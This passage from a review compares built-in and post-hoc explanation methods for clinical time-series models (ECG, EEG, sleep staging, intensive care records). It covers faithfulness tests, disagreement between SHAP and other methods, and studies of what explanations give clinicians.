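The attention designs and Dynamask all highlighted mechanical ventilation and the number of other patients in the unit with resistant bacteria. This is plausible, since ventilation can cause infections and bacteria spread between patients. But Martínez-Agüero and colleagues compared the heatmaps only by eye and did not measure faithfulness. The heatmaps also explain different networks, because Dynamask was applied to one without attention.

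The study does support one of Rudin's claims, that finding out what a model uses can lead to better predictions. Martínez-Agüero and colleagues ranked the variables by shuffling each in turn and measuring the loss of accuracy. When they retrained their best network on three time series and three fixed characteristics, its AUROC rose from 0.767 to 0.843. Rudin's work on the electrical grid also led to better predictions in this way, but here the information came from a post-hoc method applied to black boxes.

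Sheikhalishahi, Bhattacharyya, Celi and colleagues (2023), in *An interpretable deep learning model for time-series electronic health records*, also relied on agreement. Their attention model for predicting delirium identified most of the ten variables that three post-hoc methods and clinical opinion ranked highest. This overlap is reassuring about the main risk factors across a group of patients, but it does not show whether any method explains an individual prediction correctly.

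### When post-hoc methods disagree

Post-hoc methods often give different answers. In *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2024) conclude that the explanations they tested are not trustworthy enough to guide treatment, though they may offer useful insights and help developers find faults in a model.

*Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of this work, describes two prediction tasks. One was to predict whether a ward patient in Brisbane would set off a deterioration alert within eight hours, and the other was to predict whether a child would return to hospital within 30 days. The team used SHAP to explain boosted decision trees and a neural network. They also applied deep Taylor decomposition to the neural network, which passes the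 prediction backwards through the network's layers.

For deterioration, the explanations agreed on the most important variable in 84% of cases, on the top two in 20%, and on the top three in fewer than 3%. For readmission, they agreed on the top variable in 55% and on the top two in fewer than 1%. These figures overstate the disagreement because many variables are near-duplicates. If one explanation lists current oxygen saturation and another lists its recent minimum, they count as disagreeing, although a doctor would respond to both in the same way.

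The hospital's system had recorded which vital sign triggered each alert, so Brankovic and colleagues could compare that vital sign with the variable ranked first in an explanation. They did this only for alerts the model had predicted correctly.

| Model | Explanation | Administrative variable ranked first | Top variable matches the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | SHAP | 37% | 48% |
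| Neural network | SHAP | 13% | 69% |
| Neural network | Deep Taylor decomposition | 2.7% | 73% |

An administrative variable, such as how long the patient has been in hospital, can never match a trigger. When cases where the explanation picked such a variable were excluded, the match rate rose to between 75 and 80% for all three combinations. SHAP may have explained the trees correctly in those cases, since the trees may have relied on length of stay. A mismatch does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful, because the trigger describes the later alert rather than the model's calculation.

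The table also separates disagreement caused by the model from disagreement caused by the explanation method. Replacing the trees with the network while still using SHAP changed the match by 21 percentage points, whereas replacing SHAP with deep Taylor decomposition on the same network changed it by only four. The model therefore seems to have mattered more than the explanation method, although the two models did not correctly predict exactly the same alerts.

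These figures are hard to reconcile with the 84% agreement. If the trees' explanation ranks an administrative variable first for 37% of patients and deep Taylor decomposition does so for 2.7%, the two methods must rank different variables first for at least a third of the patients they share. Perhaps the patients in the two analyses differed.

Brankovic and colleagues also trained each model five times. SHAP's overall ranking of variables changed little between runs, while deep Taylor decomposition was the least consistent. In a study of intensive care deaths described in the anaesthesiology review by Wang and colleagues, SHAP rankings often differed between models and from medical knowledge. Much of this disagreement may reflect real differences in what the models had learned, as with the trees and the network.

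### Choice of model and responsibility for errors

Post-hoc methods are more practical when a hospital cannot redesign the model. Du and colleagues trained their model on records from 75 million patients, and few hospitals could repeat that just to add segment scores. Madsen and colleagues note that companies usually start with an existing general-purpose model and consider explanations later. But Integrated Gradients requires access to gradients and gradient-weighted attention requires attention layers, and a vendor that sells only risk scores may provide neither.

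The advantage of a built-in explanation is clearest when something looks wrong. Suppose a chart shades the invented patient's quiet half hour at 21:00. If the model adds up segment scores and that half hour contributed 0.8, the model used something in it, and the developers should look for a fault in the model or the data. If the shading came from LIME, the model may have relied on that half hour, or LIME may have drawn too few samples. Kumar and colleagues call this ambiguity the problem of ownership. Models that are only partly interpretable by design have the same problem. In SEHM, for example, a misleading score can come from the recurrent layer or from the linear network that imitates it.

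| | Built-in explanation | Post-hoc explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost | Usually little; 0.021 in AUPRC for the interpretable STraTS | None, because the model stays the same |
| Faithfulness | Exact only if vectors stay within their segments and the last steps are linear | Varies with the method, the model and the removal rule |
| Stability | Attention weights can change when developers retrain the model | SHAP changed little after retraining, deep Taylor decomposition more |
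| Computing time | Almost none | About 3 to 300 hours for 137,778 patients |
| Choice of model | Limited to suitable designs | Wide, but some methods need gradients or attention layers |
| Source of a wrong explanation | The model or its data, if the sum is exact | The model, its data or the explanation method |

### A fair comparison

Most studies that compare built-in and post-hoc explanations change the model as well as the explanation method, so a difference in scores can come from either or both. In the TimeSliver study, most of the post-hoc methods explained a different model from the one with built-in explanations. *Explainability in action*, a benchmark on tabular health data, lists SHAP, LIME and Anchors, which can explain any model, alongside EBM and TabNet, which are models with built-in explanations.

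The solution is to apply post-hoc methods to the interpretable model as well, which *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* notes is often possible. Li and colleagues did this with SEHM. Including a black box adds a third result, as in this invented example:

| Model | Explanation | Drop in predicted risk after removing the top two half hours |
|---|---|---|
| Segment model | Built-in scores | 0.30 |
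| Segment model | Integrated Gradients | 0.28 |
| Black box | Integrated Gradients | 0.15 |

On the same model, built-in scores are ahead of Integrated Gradients by only 0.02. The usual comparison would set 0.30 for built-in scores against 0.15 for Integrated Gradients on the black box, which makes built-in scores look twice as good, but 0.13 of that difference comes from changing the model. The black box may have spread its evidence over several half hours, so that removing two of them leaves the rest. In that case, Integrated Gradients could be just as faithful on both models.

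For the comparison to be fair, several other things have to match:

- The models should have the same training data and history length and, as far as possible, the same encoder. Their accuracy should be similar, because a model that has learned little gives an explanation little to find.
- The removal test should use the same segments for every method, remove equal amounts of data, try more than one replacement rule, and include random unbroken segments as a control.
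- Researchers should train each model several times and report how much the explanations vary, as well as the time they take.

A segment model can also be used to test KernelSHAP on real patient data against known Shapley values. The test requires that the prediction is a sum of segment scores, that each score depends only on its own segment, and that a removed segment counts as zero. Removing a segment then changes the total by exactly its score, whichever other segments are present, so the Shapley values equal the built-in scores. If KernelSHAP doesn't recover these scores with a limited number of samples, it needs more samples before anyone uses it on a black box with the same segments. The test would not work with attention weights that add up to one, because removing a segment changes the weights of the others.

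Sometimes no interpretable model will be as accurate as the best black box. Researchers should report the difference in accuracy next to the explanation scores instead of weakening the black box to make the two models match. A hospital needs to know how many more patients it would miss by using the model with more faithful explanations.

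## What clinicians gain from highlighted segments

A removal test can show that a model used the half hour in which the hypothetical patient's pressure fell, but not that shading this half hour helps his doctor. At the least, the shading shows the doctor where to look, which saves more work on longer recordings. Eight hours of sleep contain 960 30-second epochs, and a two-day ECG contains about 200,000 heartbeats. To choose a treatment, the doctor also needs to know what the model found in the shaded stretch.

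### Location and meaning

The ST segment of an ECG is the short stretch between the tall spike of a heartbeat and the wave that follows it. Normally it is level with the baseline. A raised ST segment can mean that a coronary artery is completely blocked, in which case doctors try to reopen it as fast as possible. A lowered one more often means that the heart muscle is getting some blood but not enough, and the treatment is usually different. Breathing or a loose electrode can also shift the trace in either direction. Shading the ST segment on a chart does not distinguish between these three cases.

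Adding a sign to the score, to show whether a segment raised or lowered the predicted risk, doesn't help much. ST elevation and ST depression both make ischaemia (a shortage of blood in the heart muscle) more likely, so a model might add 1.2 to the log-odds for either, and also for an artefact that resembles them. A cardiologist may see an elevation in the shaded stretch when the model responded to something else in it.

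The ischaemia model in *Bionic Wearable ECG with Multimodal Large Language Models* (An, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) computes attention weights over time, which An and colleagues describe as identifying critical time windows. The vector behind each weight combines the shape of single beats, the changes from beat to beat and a trend over ten beats, so a high weight could reflect any of them. A filter also removes everything slower than 0.5 cycles per second from the model's input. Such filters can distort the ST segment, so the trace a doctor sees may differ from the one the model received.

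In sleep staging, the amount of a waveform matters as well as its type. Alpha and theta waves can both occur in wakefulness and in N1, the lightest stage of sleep, and the stage depends largely on which of them predominates. Pei and Luo (2024), in *WaveSleepNet*, object that attention heat maps show the areas of focus but not which waveform is there or how common it is.

Their network divides the encoded signal into patches and compares each patch with learned waveform prototypes. If d is the squared distance between a patch and a prototype, the similarity is

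log((d + 1)/(d + ε)),

where ε is a small constant. The highest similarity in the recording measures whether the waveform is present, and the average measures how much of the signal it fills. Suppose six of ten patches have a similarity of 4 to an alpha prototype and the others have 0. The two scores are then 4 and 2.4. With only three such patches they are 4 and 1.2, so the second score registers the difference. A heat map that shaded the alpha waves would leave the reader to estimate it.

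The prototypes still have no names, so an expert has to look at the training signal behind each one and recognise the waveform. Pei and Luo find that signal by replacing parts of a recording with zeros and checking which replacement most increases the distance from the prototype, so even the picture of a prototype depends on a kind of removal test. Their model matched the most accurate sleep staging networks only when they combined several copies of it.

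### Explanations in the user's own concepts

De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, turn this complaint into a general requirement for time series models. They distinguish structural opacity, where people cannot follow a model's computation, from semantic opacity, where its variables mean nothing to its users. A clinician may struggle to reason about "timestep 47" but can work with "onset of tachycardia", an abnormally fast heart rate. By this standard, if a model's last step is an exact sum of segment scores, clinicians can follow the calculation, but that step can still be semantically opaque if they don't know what the segments represent.

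Their remedy, semantic alignment, has three parts:

- Given the recording so far, each variable inside the model should equal a concept that the user understands. If Uₜ is the variable and Cₜ the concept at time t, the condition is P(Uₜ = Cₜ | data up to t) = 1.
- Variables that the model projects into the future should keep their meaning, so the same condition applies to the forecast for time t + 1.
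- The relations between concepts should stay within limits that the user accepts. A doctor might insist, for example, that more severe shock never lowers the predicted risk of death.

De Felice and colleagues suggest training such a model on a weighted sum of its errors in the final prediction, the current concepts and the forecast concepts. They warn that without the last term, the concepts can drift over time even if each current value is accurate.

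The main practical benefit would be that users could correct the model. Suppose the model wrongly classifies the invented patient as being in shock after his arterial line is flushed. His doctor could change that concept to "no shock", and the model would update all its later estimates. With a shaded segment, the doctor can only disregard the prediction. Kumar and colleagues' network, which makes forecasts for each organ system, already comes close to this design.

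Highlighting a segment shows clinicians where to look, but how much more explanation they need depends on the recording. De Felice and colleagues accept that constraining a model's computation is enough to make it interpretable when its inputs are already concepts people reason with. Mean arterial pressure is close to such a concept. If the explanation scores each variable separately, a doctor who sees shading over a fall from 72 to 56 mmHg can identify the event without help. Explaining the segment through concepts would add more for an EEG or a pattern spread over several variables.

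The argument is weaker on accuracy. De Felice and colleagues say that concept-based models can match black boxes, and that when the list of concepts is incomplete, developers can add a pathway that bypasses them. But if the concepts add 0.5 to the log-odds and the bypass adds 1.5, the concepts account for only a quarter of the total. De Felice and colleagues call controlling this leakage an open research problem. They also propose language models as a cheaper source of concept labels, which would make the meaning of a concept depend on how another model assigns the labels.

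De Felice and colleagues also do not test whether clinicians make better decisions with aligned models. This matters because medical names added little to accuracy in Oded and Shahar's diabetes study.

### What clinicians asked for

For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians, six from intensive care and four from emergency medicine, for 45 to 60 minutes each. Half of the ten were still in residency training. The intensive care clinicians imagined an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about. The emergency clinicians imagined a high urgency score for a patient who looked well.

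The clinicians saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which variables had driven a prediction, both for individual patients and across all patients. In intensive care, they also wanted to see the change in the patient's state that had led to the prediction. Shading a half-hour segment partly meets this second request because it shows when the change happened, but not what changed.

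The clinicians also made requests that had little to do with segments. They wanted a measure of certainty for each prediction, and some suggested suppressing alerts when the model was unsure, because they already received too many. They accepted that models make mistakes as long as they could tell where a model falls short, for instance when it lacks part of a patient's history. Tonekaboni and colleagues add that an explanation should be relevant to what the clinician does next. Highlighting a patient's age is useless if the follow-up is the same at every age, and so is an alert about a patient already on the way to surgery.

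Clinicians did not like being shown similar past patients as examples when they were under time pressure, though they thought such examples could help with a diagnosis. One difficulty was that patients with the same outcome may have reached it in very different ways.

These preferences are about hypothetical tools and come from a convenience sample of ten participants at one children's hospital, most of whom already knew something about machine learning. People can also ask for information that doesn't improve their decisions.

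### Whether a doctor can judge a single explanation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unsuitable for decisions about individual patients. Explanations may still show how a model behaves in general, but users often cannot tell whether an explanation for a single patient is sensible, and they fall back on unsupported intuition.

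For example, a cardiologist who expects ST elevation may see a shaded ST segment, assume that the model found elevation too, and trust the prediction more. The shading would have had the same effect if the model had responded to baseline wander. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend rigorous validation, both on a hospital's own data and elsewhere, as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. They caution against requiring explanations for clinical use.

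In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply that this criticism applies mostly to data such as images. A single pixel has no meaning, so if an explanation highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the model recognised a kidney. In health records, each variable has a clear meaning, so an explanation that singles out a patient's body mass index and glucose may be enough for a doctor to consider whether the prediction makes sense. A doctor might also distrust a prediction because the explanation treats a worrying laboratory result as harmless, and reports of such cases could reveal a fault in the model.

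Hospital time series fall on both sides of this distinction. A single ECG sample means no more on its own than a single pixel, so the reply doesn't help much with highlighted waveforms. It works better for charts of pressure or lactate, but even there, the name of a highlighted variable doesn't establish what information the model used. The score for a potassium test, for example, can reflect the fact that the test was ordered rather than its result.

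The two sides disagree less about validation than their papers' titles suggest. Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations cannot replace validation, but they argue that hospitals can have both, and that explanations might expose an implausible model before anyone runs an expensive trial. The two sides still dispute whether seeing an explanation helps doctors notice that a prediction is wrong, and only experiments with doctors can answer that.

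### A reader study with EEG

In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested an interpretable model with people who would use it. The task was to classify intensive-care EEG samples as a seizure, one of four related rhythmic or periodic patterns, or "other".

The model compares each 50-second sample with 45 prototypes, which are real EEG samples. It multiplies the similarity to each prototype by a weight that links the prototype to a class, then adds up the results. In one example, a prototype with a similarity of 0.911 and a weight of 0.430 contributes 0.392 to the class score. These contributions add up exactly to the score, but they don't show how two samples are alike. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians must still infer how features such as amplitude and the distance between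 peaks affect the similarity. The model also compares whole samples without highlighting any part of them, so the study tests explanation by example rather than highlighted segments.

Thirteen people received invitations and eight completed the study. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties, none of them an EEG expert. Each classified the same 100 samples twice, two weeks apart, once with the model's help and once without. Chance decided which came first. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of this work, lists each reader's accuracy, which gives these averages:

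| Readers | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Five who began without it | 46% | 73% |
| Three who began with it | 49% | 69% |
| All eight | 47% | 71% |

Every reader improved with the model, by 11 to 39 percentage points. Practice cannot explain the gain, because the three who used the model first also did better with it. Readers recognised 65% of seizures with the model, up from 45% without it, so they still missed about a third. They took about 32 seconds per decision with the model and 25 without it, but the times without it varied so widely that the difference may be due to chance.

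There is little evidence that readers learned to identify the patterns by using the model. Working without it, the three who had used it two weeks earlier scored 49%, against 46% for those who had not yet seen it, and there were too few readers to make much of the difference. All seven who answered a survey felt that they had become better at identifying the patterns after the stage with the model, but nobody had told them how they had done.

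It is also unclear how much the explanation helped. The screen showed a similar prototype next to a bar chart of the model's class probabilities, and no group saw the bar chart alone. A reader who always chose the tallest bar would have scored as well as the model without looking at the prototype. Agreement between readers rose from 47% to 62%, which would also happen if they copied the model's predictions. One reader commented that "it is useful to have the probabilities", while another felt that the model was worst at finding comparable EEGs. These two comments are weak evidence, but both suggest that much of the benefit came from the bar chart.

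The study doesn't report how well readers did when the model was wrong. Barnett told TechTarget that the tool lets a medical professional confirm the patterns or decide that the algorithm has made a mistake, but the results don't show whether anyone decided it had. The samples probably also limited the number of mistakes, because Barnett and colleagues chose ones on which experts largely agreed. In the full dataset, two experts gave the same label only 52% of the time. This disagreement is also a problem for semantic alignment, since a variable cannot equal the user's concept if users disagree about where the concept applies.

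### Separating the explanation from the prediction

A hypothetical experiment shows why both missing comparisons matter. A model classifies 80 of 100 recordings correctly. Three groups of readers see its predictions, and two of the groups also see an explanation.

| What readers see | Correct answers when the model is right (of 80) | Correct answers when the model is wrong (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
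| Prediction alone | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| Prediction and a persuasive explanation | 78 | 2 | 80 |
| Prediction and an explanation that exposes errors | 72 | 12 | 84 |

The persuasive explanation raises total accuracy only because readers follow the model more often, which also means they catch fewer of its mistakes. If readers behaved the same way at a hospital where the model was right only half the time, their accuracy would be 54% with that explanation and 60% with the prediction alone. Researchers who reported only total accuracy at the first hospital would therefore recommend an explanation that lowers accuracy at the second.

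Highlighting an obvious artefact might expose a model's mistake, but highlighting a real fall in blood pressure might persuade a doctor to accept a risk estimate that the model computed from something else. A trial would therefore need a group that sees the predictions without highlighting, and enough wrong predictions of both kinds, those with an obvious artefact highlighted and those with a plausible clinical change highlighted.

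Ratings cannot replace such a trial. Clinicians judged how sensible or useful the explanations from TI-SAE looked, and an anaesthetist did the same for SEHM's explanations of two operations, but neither assessment measured whether the explanations changed a decision. Barnett and colleagues measured decisions, but on stored recordings rather than during patient care. No known trial on ECG, sleep or intensive care recordings compares a prediction with and without highlighted time segments, though one may exist.

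Wang and colleagues searched two medical databases for anaesthesia research published up to March 2026. They report that no prospective trial has compared AI with explanations against AI alone on outcomes around surgery, although they describe their search as targeted rather than exhaustive. There is more evidence for algorithms in general, including a 2024 meta-analysis they cite, in which algorithm-driven management was associated with better outcomes in several randomised trials. They also note that clinicians already act on opaque measurements, such as those from pulse oximeters, when the evidence of benefit is strong enough.
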